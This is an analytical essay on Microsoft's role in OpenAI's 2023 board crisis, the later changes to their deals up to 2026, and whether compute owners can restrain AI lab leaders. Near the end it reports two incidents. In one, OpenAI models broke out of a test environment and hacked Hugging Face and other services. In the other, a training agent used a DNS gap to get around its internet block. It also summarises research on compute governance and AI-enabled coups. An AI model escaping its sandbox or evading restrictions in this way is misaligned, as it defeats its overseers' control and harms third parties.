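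The staff letter also came after Shear's appointment, which makes Microsoft's effect hard to isolate. In it, staff complained about the board replacing Murati and cited Microsoft's promise of jobs. Many of them might have signed something similar on Monday morning even if Nadella had posted nothing. Sutskever changed sides the same day. The timing supports Toner's account but doesn't prove it, because so much else happened within about 36 hours.

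### A worked example

A small calculation shows how an offer of jobs could change the board's decision without changing its opinion of Altman. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the directors value Altman's departure at 100 if the laboratory stays intact, an emptied laboratory at 10, and Altman's reinstatement at 50. If they refuse to reinstate him, and the chance of a mass exit is *p*, the average value of standing firm is:

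100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 100 − 90*p*

Standing firm is worth more than 50 only if *p* is below 50/90, or about 56 per cent. If the directors think there is a 30 per cent chance that the staff will leave, standing firm is worth 73 and they should refuse to take Altman back. If Microsoft's offer raises that chance to 80 per cent, standing firm is worth 28 and they should take him back. The offer changes their best choice even though nobody has threatened them and their low opinion of Altman has not changed.

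The offer could make a mass exit worse for the board as well as more likely. If the staff scatter, OpenAI is ruined, but at least Altman is no longer running a leading AI laboratory. If they all go to Microsoft, he carries on with the same people at a company that has no obligation to the charity's mission. Suppose the directors value a mass exit to Microsoft at −10 instead of 10. Standing firm is then worth 100 − 110*p*, which beats reinstatement only if the chance of an exit is below about 45 per cent. A board that put the chance at 50 per cent would have refused without the offer but would give way with it, even if the staff were no more likely to leave.

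Toner may have meant something closer to this. A director who thinks that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission might value an emptied laboratory at 60, more than Altman's reinstatement. Threats to resign could not then move her, even if she were certain that the staff would leave. But if they would take their work to Microsoft, that value might drop to −10, and she would have to consider how likely they were to go.

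The effect of an offer also depends on how likely the directors already think an exit is. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, standing firm is worth 55 in the original example. An offer that raises the chance by ten percentage points lowers that value to 46, and they give way. If they start at 20 per cent, the same increase does not change their decision. The real board nearly gave way on Saturday and refused on Sunday, so it seems to have been close to indifferent between standing firm and giving way all weekend, and a fairly modest push could have been decisive.

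Concessions have the same effect. If an investigation and a board without Altman make reinstatement worth 60 instead of 50, the directors should give way once the chance of an exit passes 44 per cent. The directors accepted a better deal than the one they had refused, which is one reason to be careful about attributing the whole result to the staff or to Microsoft.

The example treats four directors with different views as one person making a calculation. It leaves out the anger, exhaustion and fear of being sued that they probably felt by Tuesday.

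### Loyalty, shares and the board's mistakes

Sutskever had badly underestimated how strongly employees would react. He testified that he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way", and denied a newspaper's claim that he had expected them to cheer the firing. He therefore went in thinking a mass exit was unlikely. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, but he seems to have thought much less about the staff than about the board's votes.

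Some of the employees' reaction was surely loyalty, but they also had money at stake, because the buyers in the tender offer had been threatening to pull out since the firing. Employees who admired Altman and employees who wanted to sell shares at the $86 billion valuation both had reason to sign the letter, and nobody has found a way to tell them apart from the signatures. Sutskever said he was not worried about his own equity on the Saturday, but he was not a typical employee, since he was a co-founder who had just voted to fire the chief executive.

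The tender offer gave employees a strong reason to demand Altman's return, but also a strong reason not to carry out their threat to leave, because leaving would have meant missing the sale. A calm board might have concluded that people about to become rich were bluffing. Microsoft's promise to match their pay, even if it was vague about the shares, made the threat harder to dismiss. The tender offer and the job offer therefore worked together, and their effects can't simply be added up.

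Other investors had no vote and a weak legal case, so they probably mattered mainly through the tender offer. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that a lawsuit from Thrive or Tiger Global was what worried the directors.

The board's own conduct is a much more likely explanation. Toner acknowledged in her deposition that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to Field and Lopatto. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

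Sutskever's own preparation was thin in places. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo. He wrote another about Brockman, which may be why some accounts describe a longer dossier. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In the memo he suggested people the directors might talk to, but he did not discuss following up with the directors and did not know whether anyone had. He had not asked Kwon about an incident that supposedly involved Kwon, or checked with Lightcap a story about Altman's previous job that he had heard through Murati. He said "It didn't occur to me" when OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named.

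The executives who might have defended the decision to fire Altman to their teams had mostly played no part in it, and they heard the same vague sentence about candour as everyone else. The directors would also have struggled to give examples without exposing Murati, whom they had just made chief executive. Whatever the reason, their silence left employees to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and four directors who would not explain themselves. Many of the complaints about Altman were serious, and the board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had documented them properly and prepared a few senior people.

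Murati's switch was especially damaging because so much of the case against Altman came from her. By Sunday she was working for his return, and Sutskever, who had written the case down, followed on Monday. The three remaining directors then had no support from anyone who had seen Altman's management from the inside. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, they could also no longer act immediately by unanimous written consent.

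Murati's defection came before Microsoft's public offer, so the offer didn't cause it. Sutskever's came afterwards, but his stated reason was the danger to OpenAI, and the executives had been warning him about that in person. He might well have changed his mind without Microsoft.

The board also ran out of alternatives. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders joined a call with the directors on Saturday or Sunday about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had first made contact. He remembered Anthropic's leaders expressing excitement and then raising practical obstacles, and said the discussions went on only "extremely briefly". Earlier press reports said instead that Amodei had simply refused to negotiate. Toner, the most supportive director, told the court that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult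 options". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. A merger might have let the directors replace some of the staff who left. After the talks ended, their new chief executive would have very little to run if the threat was real.

The board's poor preparation and the employees' attachment to Altman and their shares are enough to explain the revolt and why the directors nearly resigned on Saturday. They explain less well why the board refused on Sunday but gave way on Tuesday, since its mistakes and the tender offer were already there on Saturday. Microsoft's offer, the mass letter and Sutskever's reversal were new. Toner's testimony is the best evidence that Microsoft's offer contributed a good deal, though the letter alone might have been enough. The board was so close to giving way that it might have done so by Wednesday or Thursday even without Microsoft.

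### The jobs and the computers

The evidence that the job offer influenced the board is reasonably good, but there is much weaker evidence that the directors feared for OpenAI's own supply of compute. Toner, Sutskever and Murati are all reported as citing the risk of employees leaving, and none is reported as saying that the board gave way because Microsoft might slow down or switch off the servers. The directors also didn't consult Microsoft before the firing, which suggests that they weren't thinking of it as a supplier that might retaliate, although they may have considered this more by Monday.

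Nadella came closest to publicly describing compute as power when he told the journalist Kara Swisher during the crisis that Microsoft was not "hands off" with OpenAI and that "we are below them, above them, around them". Musk's side emphasized this remark. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that it meant complete control and called it "terrifying". She has children with Musk and his lawyers had called her as a witness, but it is easy to see why a former director would hear the remark that way.

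Nadella gave the court a more technical explanation. "Below them" meant compute, "around them" meant the interface through which developers use the models, and "above them" meant products such as Copilot. He said customers had been asking whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared, and he was trying to reassure them. "We have agency," he testified, according to Courthouse News. His explanation is plausible, because he had been reassuring customers since Friday. But a director who heard the interview on Monday would have learned that Microsoft expected to manage without OpenAI, partly because it owned the machines.

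Compute probably had more effect through the job offer. Any rich company, Salesforce included, could have made staff more likely to resign by promising to employ them and pay for their shares, so money could account for most of the rise in that likelihood from 30 to 80 per cent in the worked example. But the drop in value from 10 to −10 depends on Altman's team being able to continue the same work elsewhere, which required a very large number of chips and ideally the existing models. Without those chips, the team would have been much less of a problem for a board that wanted Altman out of frontier AI.

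When the judge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could have built powerful AI without a lot of capital, he said, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." He was talking about OpenAI's early years, but his point also applied to any laboratory that Altman might have started in November 2023. The directors knew that Microsoft could provide both the funding and the computing power at once.

How much this knowledge influenced them is far less clear. Toner's reported testimony doesn't distinguish Microsoft's job offers from the computing capacity behind them, and perhaps she never did either. Murati testified that Nadella met with the board during the crisis, but no discussion at that meeting of computing capacity, for OpenAI or for the new team at Microsoft, has appeared in reports of the trial.

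## What became of Microsoft's leverage, December 2023 to December 2026

### The observer seat and the inquiry into Altman

In December 2023, according to the CMA, Microsoft acquired the right to appoint an observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The observer had no vote, but observers normally attend meetings and read the same papers as the directors. This addressed Microsoft's most obvious complaint, that it had less than an hour's warning before OpenAI announced the firing, but it would have done little to protect Microsoft from a second surprise. Boards commonly send observers out of the room for sensitive discussions, and if the 2016 bylaws still applied, the directors could remove a colleague in writing without holding a meeting.

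Microsoft gave up its right to an observer on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying that it was satisfied with the new board's progress. But competition authorities in Britain and the United States were still examining the partnership, and Microsoft would also have had to explain the observer's role to them.

Altman had accepted an investigation as part of the settlement, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the full report private. According to the summary, the lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. They found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever's later testimony fits this last finding well.

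The lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct had not required the board to fire him, which allowed him to rejoin it that month alongside three new independent directors. Keeping him off the board had been one of the few concessions the outgoing directors won in November, and it lasted less than four months.

### What the competition authorities decided

Competition authorities wanted to know whether Microsoft had in effect taken over OpenAI. The European Commission began looking into this in January 2024. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the EU's merger rules did not apply because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission still had questions about the exclusivity terms. The FTC also began collecting information from Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies in January 2024 for a study of cloud partnerships. Its staff published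 the study a year later, describing how the deals worked without ruling on whether any broke the law.

The CMA went furthest. It opened its investigation because of Microsoft's "potentially important role in securing Sam Altman's re-appointment", and its decision of March 2025 is the closest thing to an official account of the crisis. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for firing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other OpenAI executives and hardly at all with the directors. The CMA wrote that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that the executives and staff behind the open letter also played an important part. It judged Microsoft's role in choosing the new board "not decisive".

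The CMA's account broadly agrees with the trial evidence, but it separates Microsoft's pressure from the staff's more sharply than the events support, because the staff's threat relied partly on Microsoft's promise of jobs. The two also differ slightly on who spoke to whom. The CMA found "a very limited number of direct contacts" between one Microsoft executive and one director, whereas Murati testified that Nadella met with the board. Both could be true if Nadella dealt with the board through a single director, but the CMA redacted the names.

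The CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. That legal finding applies to March 2025, not November 2023. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and it gave particular weight to changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute, the most important of which was six weeks old. It left open whether it would have found control under the contracts in force during the crisis.

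The CMA also found that Microsoft's conduct as OpenAI's compute supplier, the details of which it redacted, had limited what OpenAI could sell and made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies on other clouds. Microsoft's commercial rights also mattered. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft seems to have been content with OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT on Apple devices.

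Some critics suspected that politics had influenced the CMA's decision. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* noted that the decision came a day after the CMA launched its formal inquiry, when the government was pressing regulators to focus on economic growth. The one-day gap does little to support the suspicion, because the CMA had already been gathering evidence for 15 months. Government pressure may still have played a part, but the published reasoning would support the result without it.

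### From exclusive supplier to first refusal

By then, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to loosen the exclusive-cloud clause. The clause had become awkward for both because OpenAI needed more computing capacity than Microsoft could provide, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI had also found other sources of money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a large credit line with a group of banks.

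On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have only a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new capacity. If OpenAI wanted 100,000 more GPUs and Microsoft could deliver only 60,000, the earlier exclusive clause would have required OpenAI to wait for the other 40,000 or get Microsoft's permission to rent them elsewhere. Under the new terms, OpenAI had to ask Microsoft first but could then get the other 40,000 from a competitor. Microsoft could still take whatever business it wanted, but it could no longer keep OpenAI short of chips by refusing to supply them.

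One exception was that OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, stayed exclusive to Azure. The CMA mentioned other "important limitations" that it mostly redacted. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. The same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. Stargate gave OpenAI's researchers a second source of future chips, although it would take time to build.

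The competition inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to stop being OpenAI's only compute supplier, since Microsoft was trying to show that it did not control the company. Eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice".

### What Microsoft obtained for its approval

OpenAI also wanted to replace its capped-profit company with one that had ordinary shares, which required Microsoft's consent. OpenAI complained to the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA classed Microsoft's right to consent as an ordinary investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

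According to Ámbito, the negotiations took nearly a year and were often hostile. OpenAI (2025) announced the result on 28 October. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against a public purpose. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of it, worth about $135 billion, while the nonprofit got 26 per cent and kept control. The deal also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, which had been $92 billion.

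OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, which had been due to end in 2030, now ran to 2032 and included models built after AGI. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer cut Microsoft off just by declaring AGI.

In return for shares and a very large order from OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which it had accepted in place of exclusivity nine months earlier. OpenAI could now run everything except its API on any cloud, so Microsoft lost most of its say over where OpenAI bought compute.

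One of the smaller terms in the announcement was that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which suggests that an earlier contract had restricted it from doing so. If that restriction already applied in November 2023, Altman's new team at Microsoft might have breached it, and OpenAI's remaining directors would have had a stronger legal case than anyone realised at the time.

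### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

Within days of gaining this freedom, in early November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS, the supplier it had left for Microsoft in 2016. According to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*, which seems to be a repost of another outlet's article, Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Its conditions included exclusive hosting of an OpenAI product called Frontier and of "stateful" technology.

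The distinction between stateful and stateless services became worth a lot of money. A stateless API treats each request separately, so the customer's software must resend the earlier conversation each time. A stateful service keeps a record of what has happened from one request to the next, which is useful for AI agents that work on a task for hours. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of Amazon's announcement, Microsoft insisted that Azure was still the exclusive host of the stateless API, even for requests that came through Amazon, and that Frontier would stay on Azure. According to index.vn, the Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action.

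This was a serious quarrel over compute, and Microsoft reportedly considered a lawsuit. There are no reports that it considered slowing OpenAI's servers. It had a contract it could take to court, and by then OpenAI was one of its most valuable customers.

They settled the matter on 27 April, when OpenAI already had deals with both AWS and Google Cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft announced that OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud, and that Microsoft's own licence, which still ran to 2032, was no longer exclusive. Azure remained OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", much as it had been in 2016, and would normally get new products first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, whatever happened with AGI, up to an undisclosed total.

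No later agreement seems to have replaced these terms. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), an article for German investors, described them as current on 30 November.

### Who depended on whom in autumn 2026

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 25 per cent by June 2026 and 24 per cent by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not explain the fall, but a shareholder's percentage drops when a company issues new shares to others, and OpenAI had been raising large sums. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. That round was more than nine times what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by November 2023.

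Much of the money between the two companies now goes from OpenAI to Microsoft. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to the end of September 2026, about 11 per cent of its revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills.

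Neither company appears to publish Azure's share of OpenAI's compute, which would be the most useful number. Microsoft also doesn't split the $10 billion between cloud services and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but a rough estimate is possible. TechCrunch has reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed this, and SmartAsset puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion. On those figures, Microsoft's share for one quarter would be about $2 billion. That leaves about $8 billion for cloud services, or roughly a quarter of Azure's sales of $33.2 billion. If OpenAI's revenue was higher, the cloud part was smaller. Either way, OpenAI was still buying a great deal of computing from Microsoft a year after it became free to buy elsewhere.

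Microsoft had come to rely on OpenAI's purchases. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, a questioner asked about OpenAI's 45 per cent share of the work that customers had contracted for and Microsoft had yet to deliver, according to StatementDog's record of the call, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Management replied that the other 55 per cent came from many industries and regions and was growing by 28 per cent a year.

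Microsoft has also found another AI lab to supply. Anthropic, which OpenAI's directors had considered as a merger partner during the crisis, has committed to spend $44.9 billion on Microsoft's cloud over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Microsoft could probably sell Anthropic some of the chips it took away from OpenAI, but it would struggle to replace $10 billion a quarter quickly.

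### The levers of 2023, three years later

| Lever | November 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers already running | Microsoft hosted all of OpenAI's services | Microsoft hosts a large but unpublished share |
| Future chips | OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI can buy from anyone, and owes Azure $250 billion of purchases |
| Undelivered investment | Probably a large part of $13 billion | OpenAI raises far larger sums from others |
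| Technology licence | Exclusive, but without AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Consent to restructuring | Not yet used | Used in October 2025, in exchange for the new terms |
| Jobs for OpenAI's staff | An estimated $25 billion for most or all of them | Possible, but at a much higher price |
| Place on the board | None | None, after an observer seat that lasted seven months |

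Microsoft could still shut off the Azure servers that OpenAI uses, and OpenAI could not quickly move that much work to another cloud. But a board in dispute with Microsoft could now ask Amazon, Google or Oracle for help, which the exclusivity clause prevented in 2023. Withholding future chips would mostly send business to those companies. Microsoft could also have delayed an instalment of its investment in 2023, whereas now OpenAI could delay a payment to Microsoft.

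Microsoft could repeat the job offer in an evening, since in 2023 it took only a post from Nadella and a promise from Scott, but paying for it would be much harder. At the same share of OpenAI's valuation as in the 2023 estimate, the offer would now cost $248 billion, or about 20 months of Microsoft's profit at the September quarter's rate. That figure is probably too high, because heavy outside investment since then has likely shrunk the staff's share of the company. Even at half the price, the board would have good reason to doubt that Microsoft would pay for everyone. An offer to the hundred or so researchers who matter most to the next model would be more credible.

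Microsoft would also lose money if OpenAI's staff left. Its 24 per cent stake was worth about $204 billion at the March valuation, and much of that value would disappear. Microsoft would therefore be reluctant to start an exodus, but not to hire researchers who were leaving anyway. The stake would lose its value whoever hired them, and Nadella would have the same reason as in 2023 to want them at Microsoft rather than Google.

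The new team would have a clearer right to OpenAI's technology than it would have had in 2023. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft has rights to the models' weights and fine-tuning code until 2032, and to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. If Microsoft used this technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would have to stay under a limit on computing power. OpenAI described the limit as far above the computing power of the systems used to train leading models in 2025. It is unclear whether the April 2026 amendment kept the limit.

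The employees' financial position has changed less than one would expect from the valuation. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that Altman had since ruled out a listing that year as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety. Until OpenAI lists, staff who want to sell shares need private buyers, who could again threaten to withdraw if the board fired Altman.

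The board is less likely to try to fire Altman again now that removing the chief executive takes a two-thirds vote. If it did try, Altman could again ask Nadella which new directors Microsoft would accept, since he didn't need a contract to do that in 2023. But Amazon and SoftBank have also invested in OpenAI, and they would presumably expect him to ask them too.

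## Whether owners of computing power restrain the people who run AI labs

Some researchers hope that the companies that own AI data centres could stop reckless or malicious people from misusing AI, perhaps including a lab's own leaders. Those leaders can hide a plan from their directors and copy a model's weights onto a drive, but they need a data centre to train the next model or run thousands of copies of the current one, and that data centre often belongs to another company.

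### The case for compute owners as a check

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published three months after the OpenAI crisis, argues that computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. (Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI.) Anyone who has a copy of data, an algorithm or a model can pass it on without losing it, so governments find these hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and their owner can refuse to let someone use them. Sastry and colleagues call this "excludability". Large groups of chips also use so much power that they are easy to detect. Their output is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them.

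*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud companies could use this power. It compares them to banks, which check who their customers are, keep records and act against illicit payments. A cloud company could protect models from theft, record who uses a lot of compute, and compare that use with what the customer declared. It could cut off customers who break the rules, or take milder steps such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips. The law might forbid it to supply a very large training run until the lab proved that it had notified the government.

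In most of these proposals, the owner enforces rules that somebody else made. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to have legal obligations. They also suggest that cloud companies could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them, which is the closest they come to relying on the owner's own judgement. Sastry and colleagues discuss the option of multiparty control, which would require several parties to agree before a risky training run could start. They also list concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

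So neither paper predicts that an investor with a cloud business will discipline a lab's chief executive. That prediction would also require assuming that the investor finds out what the chief executive is doing and wants to stop it, and that the lab has nowhere else to buy compute.

*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's 2025 summary of work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, addresses the extreme danger of a small group using AI to seize power. It recommends that labs disclose what their models can do and how they are using their compute. Labs should also share their models' capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Governments would make this compulsory through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI, in which one investor had privileged access to one lab, falls well short of these recommendations.

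The hopeful argument, that owners of computing power can restrain the people who run AI labs, may get stronger as AI improves. In 2023 a chief executive with a dangerous plan would have needed several hundred researchers to go along with it, and they could have stopped him by walking out. If AI systems did most of the research, he would need far fewer people and probably even more chips. The owner of those chips might then be one of the last outsiders who could refuse him.

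### How Microsoft's conduct compares

In November 2023, Microsoft had the power to restrain the people who ran OpenAI, because OpenAI could not have replaced Azure quickly. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made Azure its exclusive cloud provider, and chips were scarce.

But Microsoft knew very little about the dispute. It had a short phone call and a vague public statement to go on, without the Sutskever memos and Murati screenshots that the directors had. According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can probably tell whether a large job is training a model or serving users, and estimate how much compute it consumes. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot check what data went into the training or whether the lab ran a particular safety test. The complaints about Altman concerned what he told the directors and how he treated colleagues, so Microsoft could not have learned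 of them from records of chip use.

Microsoft also had commercial reasons to want OpenAI to carry on as before, since its products depended on OpenAI's next models. It dealt mainly with OpenAI's executives and rarely with the directors. This is normal between a supplier and a customer, because executives place the orders and negotiate the contracts, but it means a compute owner is likely to know and trust the people it is supposed to restrain.

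Cutting off OpenAI's compute would have been a poor way to restrain one person. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's whole account as highly feasible, but say a provider cannot yet block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. The board could dismiss Altman without interrupting the rest of OpenAI's work, at least until the staff objected.

Microsoft's job offer was closer to what Sastry and colleagues call "allocation", which means influencing which AI systems get built, when, and by whom. They wanted policymakers to steer compute towards safe and beneficial projects, whereas Nadella promised "resources" to a chief executive the board had just dismissed and to colleagues who joined him. An owner of chips can grant access as well as deny it, and in this case that strengthened OpenAI's executives against the directors legally responsible for supervising them.

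### What can be said for Microsoft

The board never properly explained its decision, and a supplier that backed every board regardless of its reasons would be dangerous too. If four directors had dismissed a careful chief executive to give the lab to a friend, most people would be glad if the compute owner offered the researchers somewhere else to work. Microsoft could not easily tell whether the board had good reasons. Meanwhile, its customers were worried about their products, and 770 people at OpenAI did not know whether the company would survive the week.

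Nearly all of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back. If they had been glad to see him go, hardly any would have left even if Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so Microsoft did not simply impose its own choice on OpenAI. But many of the staff had shares to sell, and most had heard little about the complaints against Altman. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether an owner of computing power should help a chief executive, because a popular one would be the hardest to remove if he turned out to be dangerous.

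A better defence is that the board accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of trying to seize power. Microsoft might have refused him compute to turn GPT-4 against the public, but it never had to decide because nobody claimed he was about to do that.

Anyone planning serious misuse would try to hide it, so the directors' first sign of trouble might well be evasive answers. If compute owners back the chief executive until someone proves something worse than evasiveness, the directors may lose their best chance to remove him. But owners can't treat every dispute about honesty as the start of a coup.

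Altman also accepted an investigation and a temporary loss of his board seat. These were real concessions, but the departing directors won them, so they are weak evidence that Microsoft restrained him.

These replies justify Microsoft in asking for an explanation, keeping OpenAI's servers running and reassuring customers. They are less convincing as a defence of offering everyone a job. Microsoft could have promised to keep supplying OpenAI and waited for the investigation that Shear announced on Monday. But it would have risked losing the researchers to Google, which few chief executives with Nadella's responsibilities to shareholders would have accepted.

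### When an owner would have reason to refuse

A simple comparison gives the conditions under which a self-interested owner would cut off a lab. Let *q* be the probability, in the owner's view, that the lab's leaders will do serious harm if it keeps supplying them. Let *H* be the owner's own losses from that harm, *L* the legal penalty for having supplied them, and *C* the cost of refusing. If refusing would prevent the harm, the owner should refuse when:

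*q* × (*H* + *L*) > *C*

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that refusing to supply OpenAI for three months would cost Microsoft $10 billion. If Microsoft thought the chance of harm was 10 per cent, refusing would be worthwhile only if the harm would cost it more than $100 billion in losses and penalties. If better evidence raised the chance to 50 per cent, the threshold would fall to $20 billion. The threshold would also be $20 billion at the original 10 per cent if Microsoft could rent the idle chips to other customers, so that refusing cost it only $2 billion.

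An owner is therefore more likely to refuse if the harm falls on the owner, if it can see the evidence, if it has a legal duty to act, and if someone else can do the insiders' work. None of these conditions held for Microsoft in November 2023.

**Harm to the owner.** Altman's alleged lack of candour did Microsoft very little harm, but the board's attempt to deal with it put Microsoft's products and investment at risk. An owner might be more directly affected by the sort of harm OpenAI's models caused in July 2026, when they broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the next victim were a large Azure customer, Microsoft would have to answer to that customer. But if a small group seized political power, the whole population would be harmed,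 and an owner allied with the group might even profit.

Microsoft could measure OpenAI's use of its machines, but it had no independent way to check the complaints about Altman. Outside evaluators could give compute owners better evidence to act on than a phone call, if they shared their findings with those owners. Raj (2026) reported in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* that in September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and that Nadella welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators. As reported, Altman's promise does not include sharing the evaluators' findings with compute owners.

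In 2023 Microsoft had a contract to supply OpenAI with computing power and no known legal duty to withhold it. Heim and colleagues based their proposals for the United States on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, under which cloud companies would have had to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. These requirements would not have covered OpenAI, which was not a foreign customer, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

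American officials have since put pressure on the developers instead. In October 2026 a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to report incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. The reported warning included no instruction for cloud companies to stop supplying computing power to any developer.

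The board found two interim chief executives, but neither could have replaced several hundred researchers. Microsoft had no team that could easily build a successor to GPT-4, so backing the board meant relying on OpenAI's staff to stay. Refusing OpenAI is easier for Microsoft now that it sells compute to Anthropic and is developing its own frontier models (HotHardware, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). But a company that competes with a lab also has a bad reason to refuse it, and could use safety as an excuse to hold it back.

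An owner that meets all four conditions still can't stop a lab that has other suppliers. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could split their work among several cloud companies to evade the rules, and recommend standard reporting across all of them. OpenAI now buys compute from Amazon and has a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle, so Microsoft could slow it down but probably couldn't stop it.

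Microsoft may already have declined to supply OpenAI with more compute, though as a business decision. In March 2025 the investment analysts TD Cowen suggested that Microsoft had cancelled or postponed leases for at least two gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. They attributed this to a decision not to support OpenAI's additional training, Computer Weekly reported. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced Stargate, its data-centre venture with Oracle and others.

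Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to rescue a chief executive, but also to stop him. A rule that applied to all the suppliers would avoid the difficulty in stopping him.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models in 2026, without any reported pressure from Microsoft. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety rules. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when it restarted it under new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path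 to Astra* (2026).

Altman described the decision as OpenAI's own. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if the models' capabilities outpaced safety work. OpenAI told the government about its plans, and a White House official described the disclosure as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

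The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in a training run was supposed to have no live internet access, but it found a gap in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

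No public report appears to describe Microsoft as having a role in either decision. OpenAI's two posts about the August pause do not mention any cloud provider. Microsoft may have discussed the pauses with OpenAI in private, but there is no sign that it asked for them or threatened to impose them.

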